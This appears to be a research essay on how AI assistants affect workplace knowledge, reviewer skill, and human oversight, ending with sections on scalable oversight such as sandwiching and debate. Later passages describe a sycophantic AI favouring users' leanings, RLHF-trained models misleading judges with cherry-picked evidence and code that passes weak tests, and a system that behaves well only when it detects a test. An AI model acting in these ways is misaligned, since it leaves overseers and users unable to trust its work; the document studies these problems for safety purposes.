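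Hao, Xu and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, *Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers.

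To measure this range, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into map-like coordinates, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support chats, and calculated the distance from the center of a sample to its farthest paper. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that scientists gathered around popular results without building on each other's work.

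The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it move toward those subjects. But scientists who chose AI may have already differed from the rest, and most of the papers used methods older than chatbots. Hao and colleagues also point out that a narrower focus can help scientists replicate results and solve important problems. If there is an error here, it is that some questions get too little attention.

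None of these studies counted how often two people with the same assistant gave the same wrong answer. A firm could measure this fairly cheaply by giving the same 50 unusual cases to agents with the assistant and similar agents without it, then comparing their answers case by case.

### When agreement is an improvement

If people are moving toward the right answer, their choices should become more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports this pattern in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI before making it.

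The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 SD, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected them to drive these people further apart. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 SD. The likely explanation is that the AI also gave people useful information they had not considered, and that this outweighed the sycophancy.

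This is good evidence that convergence can go along with better decisions. It doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes were more alike, because the researchers measured the gap between two groups' choices. Decisions can improve while mistakes become more alike. Suppose that an average of five in 100 agents get each case wrong without an assistant, and that with one, all 100 get the same 1% of cases wrong and none get the others wrong. Customers still get 80% fewer wrong answers, which is usually a good trade.

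A shared error can also be easier to correct. If 100 agents each have a different misconception, their managers have to find and correct each one in weekly meetings that cover only a few chats. If all the agents send the same wrong suggestion, one person can report it and the developers can fix it for everyone.

Finding the error may be easier too, as long as agents still notice different things. If each of 100 agents independently has a 2% chance of spotting a wrong suggestion, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. But if the agents all learned the job from the assistant and know the same things, they will tend to notice the error together or not at all. If they always do, the chance falls to 2%. Managers may also miss an error that everyone makes, because they often look for agents whose results differ from the team's.

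### How a mistake could outlast its cause

An error lasts longer if the assistant is trained on chats it has influenced. When a top agent sends one of the assistant's wrong suggestions, the chat looks like any other example of a top agent's work, and developers may give it extra weight when they train the next version. Top agents at the support desk followed more suggestions over time, so they would have supplied fewer original solutions for training later versions.

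Suppose the usual fix for a fault stops working after a product update. Of 100 top agents, 40 would use a new fix and 60 would still use the old one. The assistant has learned from past chats and suggests the old fix to all of them. If half of the 40 accept the suggestion, the next version has only 20 examples of the new fix to learn from, and it will suggest the old one too.

What happens next depends on what agents know for themselves. If 40 of them still know the new fix and half keep using it, the number of examples stays at 20. But if those who went along with the assistant come to believe in the old fix, or if newcomers who learned from the assistant replace them, the number could fall to 10 and then to 5, until hardly anyone is left to question the suggestion.

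Unusual cases are the most vulnerable because the records contain so few of them. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) describe research by Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse", in which generative models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the rarest kinds of example. Kallel and El Louadi use this only as an analogy for what might happen to human knowledge. At a support desk, model collapse itself could occur, because the next assistant would train on text that the last one had suggested.

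Developers can weaken this loop. If customers return because the old fix failed, developers can label the earlier chats as failures and train the assistant away from them. This works less well for tax advice, where a mistake may not show up for a year. Developers can also record which messages the assistant suggested and which the agents wrote themselves, then give more weight to the agents' own messages. The corrections logged by Ekelhart and colleagues' system would be especially useful, because each one shows where a worker disagreed with the assistant.

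Frequent updates may not solve the problem. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study a mathematical model in which an AI system pools people's beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. They also find that replacing several specialized systems with a single general one makes learning worse on at least one subject. This gives a support desk a reason to keep separate assistants for payroll and account access, though only a theoretical one.

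### Can accurate advice use up shared knowledge?

So far the danger has come from wrong advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that accurate advice could also do harm in the long run, by removing people's reason to learn. Their argument is a mathematical model, not a finding about any workplace, and it depends on these assumptions:

- People need both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
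- When people work out a case for themselves, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
- Nobody takes this contribution into account when deciding how hard to work, because each person's share of it is tiny.
- AI gives advice about the case at hand. In the basic model, it adds nothing to general knowledge and doesn't help people share it.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

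In any one period, better advice helps. People make better decisions with less effort, but the lower effort adds less to general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge changes like this:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (Xₜ + λIeₜ)]

Here Xₜ measures how precise general knowledge is in period *t*, and eₜ is each person's effort. *I* is the size of the group that shares what it learns, λ is how much a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Suppose Xₜ is 4, the group's effort adds 1 each period, and Σ² is 0.05. The next value is 1 / (0.05 + 1/5), which is 4 again, so learning just makes up for what goes out of date. If AI leads people to halve their effort, Xₜ gradually falls and levels off at about 2.9.

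This loss becomes a collapse only if effort also keeps falling as general knowledge shrinks. That can happen because a person who knows little about diseases gains less from studying a patient's symptoms and so has less reason to try. The outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The critical value for the elasticity of effort is 4, at which a 10% drop in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Below that value, general knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't disappear. Above it, general knowledge can fall to zero when it starts out too low, and once the AI's advice is accurate enough, knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

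The model therefore implies that, beyond some level of accuracy, more accurate advice can make people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator might deliberately make advice less precise. This would be very hard to justify to a patient who needs a diagnosis today, particularly since the original paper doesn't estimate how strongly people react to more accurate advice. Kallel and El Louadi call the strength of that reaction the model's pivotal unknown. They expect it to differ between fields, and professional standards can keep people learning even when AI would let them stop.

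The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also doubtful, since AI already helps scientists predict the structures of proteins and design new ones. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates new knowledge. They find that the same forces operate as long as AI-generated knowledge can't fully replace what people learn, but a collapse then leaves some general knowledge instead of none.

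The evidence so far is thin. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Programmers were probably asking ChatGPT instead, where others couldn't read the answers. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company websites, and that people may have spent the time they saved on harder problems. Riva and colleagues describe the collapse as a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organization.

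A support desk differs from the model in two ways that make a collapse less likely. First, its assistant spreads what top agents know as well as advising on the case at hand, and in the model, better sharing of general knowledge always makes people better off. Second, the desk has an employer, who benefits from whatever agents add to the shared knowledge and can pay them for it. The employer could have top agents handle some chats without the assistant and write up what they find, which would give later versions of the assistant some answers that didn't come from earlier versions.

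## What does this mean for oversight by less experienced people?

Even if a firm's experts handle some cases unaided, the everyday checking of the assistant falls to whoever is on shift, often a novice. This checking is a form of oversight, which means reviewing an AI system's output with the power to correct or reject it. Two numbers determine how many of the assistant's mistakes reach customers:

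errors that get through = assistant's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors. Errors then reach customers in 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of cases. The firm buys a better assistant, which is wrong in only 5% of cases, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches just 20% of its errors. Errors still reach customers in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of cases, even though the assistant makes half as many.

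A manager who looks only at finished work would see 96% of cases handled correctly both times. But the reviewer used to remove six errors from every 100 cases and now removes one. If a product update pushes the assistant's error rate back up to 10%, the now-relaxed reviewer would let errors through in 8% of cases, up from 4% when they were alert.

For routine work, a good enough tool makes up for a weak reviewer. The trouble is with unusual cases, which are too few to affect the average much but can be very expensive. These invented figures for 1,000 chats show how the average can improve while the damage grows:

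| | Old assistant, alert reviewer | New assistant, relaxed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 990 routine chats: assistant's error rate | 10% | 3% |
| Share of those errors caught | 60% | 20% |
| Routine errors that get through | 40 | 24 |
| 10 unusual chats: assistant's error rate | 50% | 40% |
| Share of those errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Unusual errors that get through | 1 | 3.2 |
| Total cost, at $10 per routine error and $5,000 per unusual one | about $5,400 | about $16,200 |

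The share of chats handled correctly rises from 95.9% to 97.3%, but the cost of the errors triples. Review is therefore most useful for catching mistakes that are serious, hard to reverse or slow to be noticed, such as a missed security breach or a payroll tax error that nobody discovers for a year.

### Juniors who review what they can't yet write

Law firms are moving junior staff from writing drafts to reviewing them. *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, by the patent firm SLW, describes this change and argues that reviewing a competent-looking draft takes more judgment than writing from a blank page. In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, the lawyer Stevie Cline calls this a "bootstrapping problem" for beginners, because critical review requires the expertise that drafting used to develop. For example, an experienced lawyer notices that a memo omits the controlling case because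 she once omitted one herself and a partner corrected her.

The experiment with software developers supports part of this argument. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) chose quiz questions to test the skills people need to check an AI's code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main concepts. They left out writing code, which they expected to matter less as AI does more of it. The group with AI did worse on the quiz and wasn't significantly faster at the task. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

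Cline also claims that, for learning, a competent AI draft is worse than no draft at all, but that goes too far. People in the cover-letter study learned from a good AI example, and junior patent lawyers who spent three months with an assistant were, on average, no worse at correcting a flawed draft than juniors who had no assistant. But that doesn't mean they were ready to review alone. Early-stage radiology residents chose the wrong next step in 55% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 11% for advanced residents. If those shares held for a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, early-stage residents would make about 2.7 mistakes per 100 cases because of bad advice, and advanced residents would make 0.5.

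### Remedies and what they cost

Making people think before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with about 200 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people liked them less, as Riva and colleagues note, and they mainly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking. A firm that imposes such prompts on reluctant staff may find that they type anything to get past them.

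People may still abandon a right answer after making a first attempt, as some of the dermatology physicians did when the AI disagreed with them. First attempts also take time. An agent at the support desk handled roughly 20 chats in a full day. If deciding on her own first move adds two minutes to a chat, doing it every time would take 40 minutes a day, while doing it in one chat out of five would take eight. The second seems manageable, and it would give her manager a regular sample of her unaided choices. Experts may need such practice too. Cline cites research in which pilots' skill at flying by hand depended on how recently they had done it, not on their total hours in the air. Aviation regulators responded with guidance on manual flying and periodic proficiency checks, and Cline points out that the legal profession has nothing similar.

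SLW has built a program to train juniors to catch mistakes directly. They receive AI-written work with deliberate flaws, along with the source documents, and have to find what is wrong before anyone relies on it. The design is sensible because juniors can make mistakes without harming clients, but the firm reports no results. A trainee could learn to spot the kinds of flaws instructors plant and still miss the ones a newer model makes. She could also become suspicious of everything, so the exercises should include sound drafts, and instructors should count how many of those she rejects.

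The same exercises can measure the missed share, the number in the model that firms usually don't know. If a reviewer sees 50 planted errors and catches 30, her catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether she catches most errors or hardly any. Planting errors in live work would give a more realistic figure, since people on a training course know to look for mistakes. But someone would have to remove every error she missed before it reached a customer.

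Firms can also send unusual cases to senior staff. The argument for this comes from experiments in which experts caught more errors than novices, not from a trial of the arrangement itself. If 100 agents each handle 20 chats a day, sending 5% of chats to seniors would create a full workload for five people. Juniors would also lose the most instructive cases, unless they propose an answer first and later hear what the senior did.

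Recognizing the unusual case is a bigger difficulty. A filter that sorts chats by topic would miss the customer who sees another company's invoices, and a novice who doesn't see why the customer's remark matters won't pass it on. Simple rules, such as sending any mention of another customer's data to a senior, can help with dangers people have anticipated. For the rest, seniors could review a random sample of unflagged chats, which would at least show how much the routing misses.

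### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, according to the text on activeMind.legal. INNOQ's plain-language summary, *Article 14*, explains that they must also be able to intervene and override the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

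These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The dates moved partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. A support assistant that answers questions about software would probably not count as high-risk.

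Naming automation bias in a law gives reviewers grounds to ask for more time or better information. But reviewers who know about the bias can still miss errors. In the Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations seem to have misled physicians who had been trained to evaluate AI output. A firm could meet the wording of Article 14 with a warning label, a training video and an override button, without ever measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch. The forthcoming standards could require firms to measure this.

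### Where the next reviewers will come from

A firm that relies on seniors to catch serious errors must replace them as they retire, usually with people who started as juniors. Suppose a profession hires 100 beginners a year and half of them eventually become good reviewers. If it hires only 80, and only 40% of those become good reviewers because AI does the work they would have practiced on, it gets 32 a year instead of 50. Neither change looks dramatic alone, and the shortage would take years to appear.

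Some evidence suggests that the first of these changes has begun. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

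The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI rather than work alongside it. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. That would make sense if firms were keeping the people who can check AI's work and hiring fewer of those who used to learn by doing that work themselves.

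Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, and there are good reasons not to blame AI for the whole gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. On their account, employment fell later because firms had stopped replacing people who left. Higher interest rates could have caused such a slowdown. In the payroll data, however, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 percentage points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

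Education makes more difference. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9. Something other than AI, such as a general glut of graduates, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. We can't tell which from the payroll data. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

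Other data are mixed. *You're (not) Hired*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, found that hiring of young workers fell abruptly around ChatGPT's release compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. It attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline in employment to monetary policy. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is less reassuring about the supply of reviewers than about unemployment, since a graduate who takes a restaurant job instead of a junior software job is employed but isn't learning to check code.

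If firms hire fewer beginners this year, there will be fewer experienced people to review work in ten years, whether the cause is AI or interest rates. But the cause affects what would help. Hiring that fell because of interest rates should recover by itself, while a firm that no longer needs beginners' output would have to hire them for what they will know later. Each firm has a reason to leave that expense to its competitors and then recruit their senior staff.

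### When the system knows more than its supervisors

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, faces a more extreme version of the same problem. A novice at a support desk has colleagues who know the right answer, but as AI systems surpass experts, there may be nobody who can tell by looking whether the work is right. This also makes oversight methods hard to test, because researchers need to know the correct answer to check whether supervisors reached it.

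In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this that became known as "sandwiching". Researchers choose a subject in which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check their answers. If a method works for the non-experts, it might also work for experts who supervise a system that knows more than they do.

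Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and questions about long texts they had too little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. It was an encouraging start, but as models improve, there are fewer subjects in which experts are still far enough ahead of the model to check it.

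A workplace with novices, an assistant and senior staff already has everything a sandwiching experiment needs. The mammogram experiment had much the same structure, with inexperienced readers, an AI that was sometimes wrong, and researchers who knew the right ratings. A firm could run its own by having novices decide a set of cases with the assistant and seniors grade the results without knowing who had used it.

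Training a model to produce answers that people approve of can make its mistakes harder for supervisors to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by giving people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. After the training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The trained model had learned, for example, to select only the evidence that supported its answer and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

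In terms of the missed-error model, the assistant's error rate stayed about the same, but the judges missed a larger share of its errors. Nobody had told the assistant to mislead anyone, but training rewarded whatever the judges approved of, and they couldn't always tell a right answer from a convincing one. A support desk that trains its assistant on customer ratings runs the same risk.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make non-experts better judges. In "debate", two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that people who couldn't read the story the question was about chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had some evidence they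 could use without trusting either side.

In two human studies from 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and the dermatology experiment, supporting evidence seemed to make people more willing to accept an AI's wrong advice. People in both experiments heard only one side. Debate may have done better because it adds an opponent with a reason to point out errors, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

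### Can AI judge the research instead?

If people can't keep up, AI systems may have to do some of the judging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

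With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure is also rough, because it usually came from comparing one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

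The models' mistakes resemble those of an inexperienced reviewer. Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but found that they did so anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points when the researchers hid the question. A support reviewer with this habit would approve a password reset because the customer had asked about logging in, and overlook the invoices.

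Experts found the task hard too. Before any discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments in which a researcher was still strongly confident after discussing the proposals. A firm that adds a second reviewer might therefore do well to ask both reviewers how sure they are, and pass the case on if either has doubts.

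The labels also don't show which proposals were actually better, because nobody carried out the proposed research. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and if they shared a misconception, a model would score well by reproducing it. A model that matched them perfectly could save them a lot of time, but the test couldn't show that it judged proposals better than they did.

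### How far the workplace evidence carries over

Some lessons from workplaces apply directly to oversight. Good results from a person and an AI working together don't show that the person could have caught a mistake, and a supervisor needs evidence from a source other than the system under review. Reviewers who all get that evidence from one source tend to miss the same errors. AI reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, since different models often make the same mistakes.

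The workplace evidence is a weaker guide to systems that might deceive. The assistants in these experiments were wrong by accident or because a researcher had planted an error, and their mistakes did not depend on who was checking. A system that behaved well whenever it detected a test would do well on planted-error exercises and sandwiching experiments, so its measured error rate would be of little use for predicting its behavior outside tests. Sending hard cases to a senior colleague also stops working once that colleague knows less than the system.

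The harm an error can do also differs between settings. A support desk can tolerate a 4% error rate because most errors are small and customers complain about many of them. If one undetected failure could do irreversible harm, average performance hardly matters, and a reviewer who catches 99% of errors may not be good enough.

In other ways, alignment researchers have an easier job than a support agent. They can spend weeks on a single answer, ask a model the same question a thousand times, or examine its internal workings. They can also ask for work in a form that is easier to check than to produce, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. No human then has to follow every step, though someone still has to judge whether the proven statement is the one that matters.
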